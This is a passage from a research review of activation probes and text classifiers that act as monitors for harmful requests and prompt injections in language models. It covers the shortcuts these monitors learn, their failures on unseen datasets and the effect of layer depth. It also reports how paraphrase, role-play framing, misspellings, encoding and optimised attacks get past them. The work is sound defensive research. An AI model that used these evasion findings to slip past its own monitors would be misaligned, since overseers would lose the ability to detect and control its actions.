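The activations improved greatly in the three models tested, and non-linear classifiers did no better than logistic regression. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also worked on other sets, with AUROCs of 0.972 to 0.982 on the 120 pairs and 0.930 to 0.973 on the 217 pairs.

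The most surprising entry is the 0.955 for word counts, which had earlier scored barely above chance. This means the harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary in ways that recur across topics. The paired harmless requests ask for things like moderation and defence, so a word-count classifier may learn the terms for such work once they help it separate the training examples. In a sense the classifier then detects intent, since requests often name the action in a verb. It would probably fail if a user described the same action in unfamiliar words.

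The MiniLM embedding did worse than word counts, perhaps because it places two requests on the same topic close together. The probes on the monitored models' activations were better by 0.07 to 0.09, so a neural representation of the text is not enough to match them here.

#### Do activations add anything to the text?

Schwarz's appendix seems to contradict this advantage. It compares activations with a "text proxy", a predictor that has only the text, and reports AUROC changes of −0.002 for both Llama and Mistral and −0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three uncertainty intervals include zero.

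The proxy behind these figures must have been stronger than either of the table's text baselines, word counts and MiniLM, with an AUROC of about 0.99. According to the intervals, adding activations could have raised the proxy's score by at most 0.007. That would bring the word-count classifier from 0.955 to no more than 0.962, but the activations alone scored at least 0.98.

Activations beat word counts and a small encoder on these pairs, but they added nothing measurable to a text-only predictor that was already nearly perfect. The appendix limits the finding to what activations add once the proxy is available. There was little room for improvement, because 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests give 4,900 comparisons, and an AUROC of 0.995 leaves only about 25 of them wrong. For an operator, the result means that a good text-only classifier can match the probe on this task, but not that a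 keyword filter or a word count would do as well. The case for using the probe instead of such a classifier then depends on its cost.

#### Matched pairs have shortcuts of their own

An earlier version of Schwarz's study gives reason to doubt the highest scores. It used a different collection of 163 pairs, produced in several batches. Schwarz tested the classifiers both by holding out random pairs and by holding out a whole batch.

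| Input | AUROC, random pairs held out | AUROC, whole batch held out |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, linear classifier | 0.895–0.929 | 0.720–0.780 |
| Word counts | 0.847 | 0.559 |
| MiniLM sentence embedding | 0.851 | 0.681 |

All the classifiers had partly learned how a particular batch was written. Word counts lost nearly all their predictive power. Removing 28 words associated with intent did not lower the word-count score on random pairs, so the cues were not limited to obvious action words. Activations also lost much of their predictive power, but they still scored 0.04 to 0.10 higher than MiniLM and at least 0.16 higher than word counts. With so few pairs, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

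The pair-trained probes also failed on XSTest. At thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs, the linear probes blocked between 80% and 93% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the MiniLM classifier blocked 92%. Learning to tell an attack from an analysis of an attack does not prepare a classifier for a question about Python. An operator would need to train on both the pairs and prompts like XSTest's, as well as ordinary requests.

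*AASE* proposes training monitoring systems on paired contrastive examples to separate signals relevant to safety from topic and style. It reports an AUROC of 1.00 for probes on Gemma-2-9B. Such a score needs a text-only result for comparison, because Schwarz obtained 0.955 with word counts.

### From "bomb" to "bread"

Wang and colleagues changed the topic of harmful prompts, rather than keeping the topic and changing the action. They used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in four sets of harmful prompts with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and length nearly the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had learned to separate the original harmful prompts from those in Alpaca or Dolly, and a correct classifier should let the cleaned prompts through.

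The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless, depending on the model and dataset. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine.

In a follow-up, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they kept their new, harmless meaning but lost the typical wording of the harmful sets. The table gives the results for probes with Alpaca as the harmless class.

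| Model | Source of prompts | Original test set, correct | Cleaned, correct | Cleaned and rephrased, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

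Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the phrasing and structure typical of harmful prompt sets. In a separate test, probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes also respond to trigger words such as "kill".

The cleaned prompts are strong evidence that phrasing affects what the probes flag, because a probe that only detected dangerous topics would not have flagged a request about bread. The final full stop that distinguishes AdvBench prompts cannot fully explain the result, since the HarmBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's copies lack it and the probes did about as badly on them.

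The experiment has two weaknesses. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example in the instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Many of the cleaned prompts are therefore probably odd English, unlike anything in Alpaca or Dolly, and a probe has to label even an unfamiliar prompt as harmful or harmless.

Wang and colleagues also do not report a control for the follow-up in which GPT-4o rephrases the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes passed those prompts too, they would be detecting little but phrasing. If the probes still flagged them, the harmful content must have influenced the result, and the recovery in the last column would show that the probes combine phrasing with content.

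The XSTest false alarms look inconsistent with the results from Schwarz's probes, which rarely flagged the same safe prompts. Training data may explain the difference. AdvBench consists of commands, such as instructions to write a script, while most XSTest prompts are questions, so a probe that had learned AdvBench's phrasing would tend to pass them. Other harmful sets contain many questions, so a probe trained on those could flag safe questions too. Both results would then depend on how the training prompts were phrased.

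### Do activations lack intent, or did training never require it?

Linear probes may fail on matched pairs and cleaned prompts because the activations do not represent the requested action clearly enough. Alternatively, the activations may represent the action, but the probe relies on topic and phrasing because those were sufficient in training.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the activations lack the needed information, and some that the probes fail to use it. They plotted activations on the two dimensions with the most variation and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions lay together. This is weak evidence of missing information, because a probe can use a direction along which activations vary too little to appear in the plot. They also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in every dataset,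 and the researchers conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But word counts can also separate the harmful prompts in those datasets (AdvBench and HarmBench) from the harmless ones (Alpaca and Dolly).

Schwarz makes the same comparison more convincingly. Qwen2.5-32B received both requests from each of 151 pairs and chose the more harmful one in 97.7% of trials. A broadly trained probe on the same model's activations ranked 87% of these pairs correctly and had an AUROC of 0.824. The comparison favours the model, which received both requests at once with instructions to look for harm. It may have computed the answer only because the prompt asked for it. Still, the model can clearly compute the distinction that the probe often misses.

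Training on matched pairs raised scores from at most 0.893 to at least 0.980 on the same models and pairs, using only a linear classifier. This also counts against the explanation that the activations lack the necessary information. Single attention heads gave a similar result. Heads that Schwarz selected on the broad data had AUROCs from 0.511 to 0.910 on the pairs, while heads selected with the pairs' own labels reached 0.979 to 0.984. However, choosing the best of many heads on the test labels inflates the second range, and the writing style of the pairs may partly explain both results.

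A method that never trained on the pairs avoids this last objection. Schwarz reviewed a separate collection of 4,082 requests in 43 categories, labelled by whether the requested action was harmful. On 3,008 of them, Schwarz fitted a whitened difference of averages:

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of harmful and harmless requests, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Topic varies greatly within both classes, so this whitening should reduce topic's influence.

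On the main 70 pairs, this probe had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked every pair correctly in all three models tested. With its threshold set on the separate collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16% to 26% of the harmless partners. On the 217 pairs, it caught 81% to 85% and blocked 5% to 7%. Schwarz chose to test this threshold after seeing that the method ranked pairs well, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The original probes used different data and a different fitting method, and it is unclear how much each change contributed. In the earlier version of the study, whitening raised the AUROC on matched pairs from 0.817 to 0.876, which suggests the training data matter as well.

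The probes therefore probably failed because training did not require them to detect intent. If so, the failures are easier to fix than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call superficial learning inherent to probing. But a false-block rate of 5% to 26% on legitimate requests is far above what operators accept for ordinary traffic, and the drop on unseen batches shows that better pairs alone may not be enough. It is still unclear how much of the remaining signal comes from the requested action and how much comes from the way a language model writes about analysis and prevention.

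### The missing test for shallow layers

Most of these results come from layers beyond the first third of the model. All the layers that Tsatsos selected for XSTest are in that range, the earliest being layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues used the last layer for the cleaned prompts, and four of Schwarz's five main probes also used later layers.

The exception is Schwarz's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 10 of 32. Layers are numbered from zero, so this is at the boundary of the first third. The probe ranked 83% of pairs correctly, the smallest share, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the layer. In the earlier version of the study, which used 70 pairs, Schwarz also tried the Llama probe at layers 12 and 14. Its AUROC rose from 0.656 to 0.695 and 0.685, respectively, within the margin of uncertainty. Schwarz later used a classifier trained on matched pairs,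 with a choice of layers in Llama. Its AUROC was 0.993, but the shallowest layer available was 14.

Two studies with shared topics tested earlier layers, and their results differ. He and colleagues' probes were already very accurate around layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, but GPT-4 had written all the safe counterparts, so a word-count classifier trained on the same data might have done nearly as well, as one did on Schwarz's pairs. On JailbreakBench, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe was weak at layer 8 of Vicuna-7B and strong at layer 16. Both models have 32 layers, so the difference in intent may become detectable about a third of the way through, too late for a monitor that uses only the first few layers.

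## Performance on datasets the monitor has not seen

An operator trains a monitor on the labelled prompts available, then runs it on requests written by other people. A held-out-dataset test simulates this by excluding an entire dataset from training and testing the monitor on it. Probes that are almost perfect on prompts from their training datasets usually do worse on these tests. The drop ranges from a few points of AUROC to a near-total failure to flag harmful requests.

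### Holding out one dataset at a time

The 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* cover direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary prompts. Fomin merged two similar ones, which left 17, and then proceeded as follows:

1. Remove one dataset, such as HarmBench, from the collection.
2. Train a logistic probe on the other 16.
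3. Score every HarmBench prompt with this probe and keep the scores.
4. Put HarmBench back, remove the next dataset and train a new probe, until every dataset has had its turn.
5. Combine the scores from all 17 probes and compute one AUROC.

Ordinary cross-validation removes a random fifth of all the prompts instead, so the probe has always seen other prompts from the same sources.

Fomin reports that AUROC across four models was 0.080 to 0.165 lower with whole datasets held out than in cross-validation. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The drop was about as large for Gemma-3-27B and roughly twice as large for two small Qwen3.5 models, whose held-out AUROCs were 0.845 and 0.829.

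Part of this gap may come from step 5. HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so it has no AUROC of its own, and its scores have to be ranked against scores that other probes gave to other datasets. As with matched pairs, correct ranking within each group does not guarantee a high AUROC over all the scores together. The combined AUROC therefore falls both when probes rank prompts badly and when their scores shift between datasets. Both problems would also affect an operator who uses a fixed threshold.

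Results varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes caught 91% of AdvBench when it was left out of training, but only 43% of HarmBench when that was left out. In the same test, they passed 99.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 83% of the harmless emails in the Enron collection. With Enron removed, nearly all the emails left in training contained attacks, so the probes may have learned to treat an email as a sign of an attack.

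The probe's 91% on AdvBench also depended on having HarmBench in the training data. When Fomin removed both datasets from training at once, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%. The 91% therefore partly measures transfer between two similar datasets.

*Latent Undertow* (2026), which Fomin co-wrote, repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and several kinds of probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The best kind averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out dataset, against 0.998 on familiar data. Accuracy depended far more on which dataset was held out (standard deviation 0.25 to 0.30) than on the kind of probe, so testing on a single held-out dataset can make almost any probe look good or bad.

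### Recognising the source of a prompt

Fomin's classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 89% accuracy, using the same activations as the harm probe. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right only about 14% of the time. Most of the datasets contain only one class, so recognising a prompt's source often reveals its label.

Fomin tried to remove information about the source dataset while keeping information about harm by deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. The directions that identify datasets therefore overlap with those that help detect attacks. Six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

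This does not prove that recognising sources causes the whole gap. Fomin also trained probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few features from a very large set. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out of training. But deleting those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated.

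### Two opposite results on HarmBench

Wang and colleagues used fewer training sources and got much worse results. They trained probes to separate Alpaca from one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly. All the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on data like their training data. The table shows the percentage of each unseen dataset that they flagged. A good probe would flag most of HarmBench and AdvBench and little of Dolly, which is harmless.

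| Model | HarmBench (BeaverTailsEval) | AdvBench (BeaverTailsEval) | Dolly (BeaverTailsEval) | HarmBench (Forbidden-Questions) | AdvBench (Forbidden-Questions) | Dolly (Forbidden-Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.5 | 34.2 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
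| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

The names in brackets are the harmful sets used in training. Probes on larger models were not reliably better, and for Gemma and Llama they were worse. Safety training made little difference. On AdvBench, probes on base models caught more harmful requests than probes on the chat versions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and slightly fewer for Gemma-3-4B.

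Llorente-Saguer also tested his probes on HarmBench after training them on only 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. They appear to transfer very well. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over 12 small models.

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

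The worst result for any single model on the unseen datasets was 0.941.

### What a fixed threshold hides

The first difference between the two studies is that Wang and colleagues count how many prompts cross a threshold set in training, while the other study reports AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a threshold of 0.5 separates harmful training prompts that score around 0.9 from harmless ones that score around 0.1. If the harmful prompts in a new dataset score around 0.4 and the harmless ones still score around 0.1, the probe flags none of the harmful prompts, but the AUROC is 1 because they all rank above the harmless ones.

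Thresholds often fail to carry over to new datasets. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one that blocked 1% of a general collection of instructions, and it blocked 26% of the benign prompts in their jailbreak benchmark. Tsatsos also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and advises operators to recalibrate on their own data. They can choose a new threshold using only recent harmless traffic. This restores the false-positive rate but does not improve how well the monitor ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

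The ranking was also worse in Wang and colleagues' experiment, as their results for Dolly show. Suppose a probe flags a share f of the harmless prompts and a share t of the harmful ones. Every flagged harmless prompt scores higher than every unflagged harmful one, so at least f(1 − t) of the possible pairs are in the wrong order. Therefore

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 20.8% of Dolly and 16.5% of HarmBench, so its AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly cannot exceed 0.83. The upper limits for all 14 probes in the table are between 0.83 and 0.95, so changing the threshold would not raise any of them to 0.96 on this pair of datasets. The actual AUROCs could be much lower. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

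Results on HarmBench alone support the same conclusion. Fomin's Llama probe caught 43% of HarmBench prompts at the default threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin trained a similar probe on a related set of 13 benchmarks and measured how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones from several sources. When they left HarmBench out of training, the AUROC on it was 0.81, which is better than the 43% suggests but far below Llorente-Saguer's result. At a 1% false-positive rate, this probe caught 24% of HarmBench prompts.

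### Training prompts, token positions and punctuation

The choice of training prompts probably explains much of the remaining difference. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, and Alpaca mostly of commands. A probe can separate them by learning that questions are harmful and commands are not. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so such a probe would fail to flag them but would flag many of the harmless questions in Dolly. This is the pattern in the table, and it would also explain how a probe can do worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their experiments with reworded prompts showed that phrasing strongly affects what their probes flag.

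Llorente-Saguer's training data did not allow this shortcut, because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of commands. His test was also easier, because HarmBench and JailbreakBench both draw partly on AdvBench. For the AUROC of 0.961, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, which the probe had seen in training. XSTest's safe prompts were new to the probe, but most are questions, whereas AdvBench's harmful prompts are mostly commands. This difference may explain why the AUROCs are higher against XSTest than against Alpaca, even though XSTest uses vocabulary chosen to cause false alarms.

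Final punctuation, which only Llorente-Saguer reports removing, may have strengthened the shortcut. If the harmful training prompts end in a question mark and the harmless ones do not, a last-token probe can separate them with almost no information from the rest of the text.

The pooling rules also differ. Llorente-Saguer took the maximum over all tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues used only the last token. The probe's position can greatly affect detection even when the training data stay the same. When Fomin moved the Llama probe from the end of the user's message to the last token of the chat format, detection rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions.

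No study has separated these causes. Training a max-pooled probe on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, with the punctuation removed, would show how much of the failure comes from the choice of prompts.

A probe that transfers well may still be detecting words rather than intent, because harmful datasets share vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes with near-perfect scores across datasets and found that removing the most predictive words from the prompts cut the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so these probes ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones in almost all pairs. The result is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, though deleting words also produces unusual text.

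### Do early layers transfer worse?

Wang and colleagues repeated the transfer test at three depths, training the probes on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca. The last three columns show the percentage of AdvBench requests that the probes caught.

| Model | First layer, accuracy on familiar data | First layer, AdvBench | Middle layer, AdvBench | Last layer, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 | 24.0 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
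| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

First-layer probes are 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data but catch only 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts. Middle-layer probes catch 32% to 46%, which is 8 to 14 percentage points more within each model. Each catch rate has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of test prompts can't explain the difference.

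The early layer does worse in all three models, but better training data could help more than a deeper layer. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the last-layer results for the same models fell by 22 to 41 points.

The comparison also leaves out results that an operator would need. AdvBench has no harmless prompts, and Wang and colleagues do not report false alarms at each depth, so the middle-layer probes might be flagging more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also did not run naive Bayes on the unseen datasets, so the first-layer probes may still do better than word counts there, even though both do well on familiar data.

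Llorente-Saguer's results are more favourable to early layers, as long as the model has run a few of them. His probes for the three versions of Llama-3.2 used layer 5 or 6 of 16, about a third of the way through the model. The probes for the chat and refusal-removed versions had the highest AUROCs of all 12 models on HarmBench against Alpaca, at 0.976 and 0.982. In Qwen3.5, the base model's probe at layer 10 of 24 reached 0.970, while the chat model's probe at layer 22 reached 0.954. These results are good evidence that a probe can transfer between datasets as similar as AdvBench and HarmBench without using the last layers, but weak evidence that earlier layers transfer better, because the models differ in other ways.

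Fomin measured only the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, from 19 to 31, but within that range depth hardly affected the detection of harmful requests. Detection stayed between 43% and 46% on HarmBench and was slightly higher at layer 19 than at layer 31 on AdvBench.

How early a useful signal appears also depends on the harmless prompts. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained last-token probes at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The best layer was early or in the middle of the model when the harmless prompts were easy to tell from harmful ones, but much later when they were harder to distinguish. Although these results are on familiar data, they suggest that an operator who chooses a shallow layer because it separates AdvBench from Alpaca may have chosen the layer where superficial differences are clearest.

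The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) summarises a prompt's activations across the model's layers in seven numbers, including the layer at which signs of harm first appear and how steadily they grow. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its F1 fell by 4 to 8 points, a smaller relative drop than for the two methods it was compared with. This may be because a detector with only seven inputs can't easily memorise the quirks of a dataset. But it needs activations from across the model, so it cannot classify a prompt after only the first few layers.

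### Evidence from prompt injection

The most detailed comparison of layers on unseen data comes from a related task, detecting indirect prompt injections. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. "Send a payment to this account" may be a normal request from the user but an attack when it appears in a bill. Unlike a monitor for harmful requests, which has to detect what the user is asking for, an injection monitor therefore has to detect whose instruction it is.

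In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested six open models as agents in four simulated applications: banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. They trained probes on two applications and tested them on the other two, for all six possible training pairs. They matched each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injected text.

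The earliest layers transferred worst. A middle layer was best for three of the six models and within 0.04 AUROC of the best layer for two more. For the sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, early layers were best, with an AUROC 0.08 higher than in the middle. A shallow layer can therefore be the right choice for a particular model, but an operator would have to test it on unseen data to know.

Even this cautious conclusion may not carry over to harmful requests, because detecting injections seems to depend more on layer depth than detecting harmful requests does. In Fomin's experiments, detection of instructions hidden in the emails, code and tables of the BIPIA dataset rose from 7% at layer 19 to 63% at layer 31, while results on HarmBench hardly changed between those layers.

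Kale and Vishwanath also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the text that the agent had just read. Few studies of unseen data do this. The table compares this classifier with a probe trained on the same kind of data. Each value is the median over the six models in new applications.

| Measure | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, formatted attacks against clean twins | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, plain-text attacks against clean twins | 0.85 | 0.78 |
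| Successful attacks caught, threshold from training applications | 82% | 38% |
| Successful attacks caught, threshold from the new application | 74% | 87% |

Here, "successful" means the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. Both thresholds allow a 1% false alarm rate on normal text from the application used to set them.

Word counts ranked the formatted attacks better than the probe did, probably because these attacks repeat the same block of text in every application. Word counts did worse when only the attacker's request remained. Their scores also dropped in new applications, so the old threshold missed most successful attacks. With a threshold set on the new application's harmless traffic, they caught more than the probe. In this experiment, the probe's main advantage on successful attacks was that its threshold carried over better, which matters less if the operator can reset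 the threshold.

Training data again made a large difference. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless text in the attackers' format to the training data, the same type of probe flagged 6% of clean twins in new applications instead of 39%. However, it also flagged fewer plain-text attacks, 58% instead of 89%. Both comparisons use the default threshold. Training on three applications rather than two hardly helped, so adding sources does not replace adding harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks.

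### Asking the model to classify the request

A monitor can also change what the model computes before the probe reads it. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe used the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction and the model answered the original message, so the instruction did not affect the reply.

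They held out whole datasets in turn and used layers from roughly two thirds of the model's depth onward. The table shows the average change relative to a probe without added text, in points of AUROC and in percentage points of TPR at 1% FPR.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC | Gemma-4-12B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, TPR | Qwen3.5-9B, TPR | Gemma-4-12B, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
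| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The gain in AUROC is at most about 4 points. Meaningless labels do nearly as well as real ones on AUROC, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the criterion it gives. Naming the real classes helps at strict thresholds, although TPR at 1% FPR varies a lot between datasets. On HarmBench, the full instruction raised the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 24% to 45%.

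An attention probe that used all the tokens of the original prompt achieved some of the gain without an added instruction. On the same Llama layer, its AUROC averaged 0.928, compared with 0.898 for the single-token probe without added text and 0.936 for the same probe with the full instruction. Much of the information the single-token probe missed without the instruction was therefore already present at other tokens.

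David and Fomin found a possible reason why probes on Gemma fail on new sources. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from benign to malicious prompts. Without added text, these directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18, so a probe that learned some of them would be of little use on a new source. Adding an instruction to classify raised the average cosine to 0.90. A direction averaged over all but one source then separated the held-out source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Other added text gave a similar improvement. In Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well without added text.

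A signal that works across datasets may thus form partly in response to the added instruction, after the model has processed the request. At each layer, the instruction's tokens can only collect what the request's tokens already represented at the layer below, and the model also has to process the instruction before it can apply it. The first few layers give the model little chance to do both, so a probe there would probably gain less from the instruction. This is an inference, because David and Fomin tested only late layers. An operator who uses the instruction with a late-layer probe also has to wait for most of the model to run, which gives up the main advantage of a shallow monitor.

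## Reworded, misspelt and encoded requests

A new dataset differs from the training data in topic, phrasing and source at once. Altering a single request is a cleaner test because its meaning stays the same. A monitor that detects this meaning should give the original and altered versions about the same score.

The table gives the effect one would expect from the way each monitor works.

| Change | Keyword filter | Word-count classifier | Sentence embedding | Shallow probe | Deep probe |
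|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Misses it if no listed word remains | Loses the replaced words | Little change | Some loss | Little change |
| Role-play framing | Still finds listed words | Diluted by the added words | Shifts toward the story | Depends on where the framing is | May follow the model's decision to comply |
| Misspelling or inserted characters | Misses the altered words | Misses them, unless it counts characters | Some loss | Some loss | Less loss, if the model recovers the word |
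| Encoding | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Works if the model can decode the text |

### Paraphrase

A paraphrase can remove the words that a word-count classifier has learned, while a probe on token embeddings may still give synonyms of those words high scores. A filter that uses sentence embeddings should lose less accuracy. A deep probe should also do well, but only if it has learned to use the meaning of the request. Wang and colleagues' last-layer probes changed most of their classifications when GPT-4o rephrased harmless prompts.

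*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) comes closest to a paraphrase test of harmful prompts. Its detector, Sentinel, probes the last token at every layer and keeps a few layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts well and respond differently to different alterations. A small neural network then classifies the combined activations from those layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layers are 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of 32, so three of the five are shallow.

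In the abstract, Liu and colleagues report that Sentinel keeps over 94% accuracy under attack while baselines drop by 32%. Neither figure matches a result in their tables, where Sentinel's average accuracy on four collections is between 90.5% and 93.7%, depending on the model. The baselines in those tables are a text classifier for sexual and other unsafe content (82.4%), Llama Guard 3 (58.3%) and the monitored model itself, prompted to rate each input's safety (64.7% to 81.5%). A separate comparison covers three detectors that use the model's internals. Liu and colleagues do not compare Sentinel with a keyword filter, word-count classifier or sentence embedding.

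Most of the prompts were written for image generators. SneakyPrompt consists of 200 prompts in which an automated method replaced sensitive words with innocent ones, and the MMA prompts were also modified to pass filters. I2P contains image prompts from real users. Labelled, the fourth collection, includes tweets and synthetic text. The table shows the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

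| Collection | Sentinel, six models | Text classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 89–100% | 82% | 57% |
| MMA | 87–100% | 93% | 50% |
| I2P | 76–100% | 43% | 37% |
| Labelled | 5–26% | 6% | 4% |

Sentinel leads the text classifier most clearly on I2P, whose prompts are unaltered. On SneakyPrompt it leads by 7 to 19 percentage points, but on MMA the text classifier beats Sentinel on four of the six models. A classifier with no access to activations can therefore handle many replaced words. These results give little reason to expect a sentence embedding to fail, though they do not show how well one would do.

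Sentinel's precision and true-positive rate on Labelled also imply that it flagged at least 90% of the harmless texts at its default threshold. Its accuracy there is about 84%, but about 84% of the texts are harmful, so flagging every text would be about as accurate. The training data may explain the false alarms, since the harmful class consisted of sexual image captions and the harmless class of sentences about home life, and a tweet may resemble neither.

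Attacks optimised against a known probe can defeat it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, such attacks always got past a single-layer probe and got past Sentinel up to 58% of the time.

### Role-play and other framing

Framing surrounds an unchanged request with a story, a role or a claim that the content is fictional. A keyword filter should be almost unaffected, because the listed words are still there. A classifier that uses each word's share of the text is more vulnerable. If a 15-word request sits in 85 words of neutral story, its contribution to the score falls to 15% of what it was. The same is true of a mean-pooled probe before the first layer. A sentence embedding represents the story as well as the request, so it probably moves toward the story's subject.

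Liu and colleagues added short framing sentences to harmful prompts and measured how many of these prompts their probes flagged at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, framing before the prompt left detection high in early layers but reduced it sharply in deeper ones. Framing after the prompt mainly reduced detection in intermediate layers. The first result is one of the few in which shallow probes do better than deep ones.

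A shallow probe may catch a request that follows added framing partly because the prompt still ends with the same words, so the last token's activation has changed little by that layer. In both models, the average cosine distance between the original and altered activations was about 0.09 when the framing came first, against 0.47 when similar framing came at the end.

That helps when the framing is a pretext, but sometimes the words before a passage make the request harmless, as when someone asks a model to explain why the instructions that follow are dangerous. A shallow last-token probe that mostly reflects the end of the prompt would flag this request too. Liu and colleagues measured detection by layer only on harmful prompts, so their results do not show how often it flags harmless requests like this one.

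They also report that role-play and similar framing reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. If so, a probe can still be useful after the model stops refusing. The early-layer result agrees with *EEG-Defender*, but it does not settle that paper's disagreement with *JailbreakLens*, because Sentinel's training classes also differ in topic.

### Misspellings and inserted characters

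A keyword filter that lists "phishing" misses the word if one letter is wrong, and a word-count classifier does too unless the same misspelling occurred in its training data. A classifier that counts three-character sequences can still match part of the word, because a wrong letter in the middle of "phishing" changes only three of its six sequences. Inserting a character between each letter and the next changes all six.

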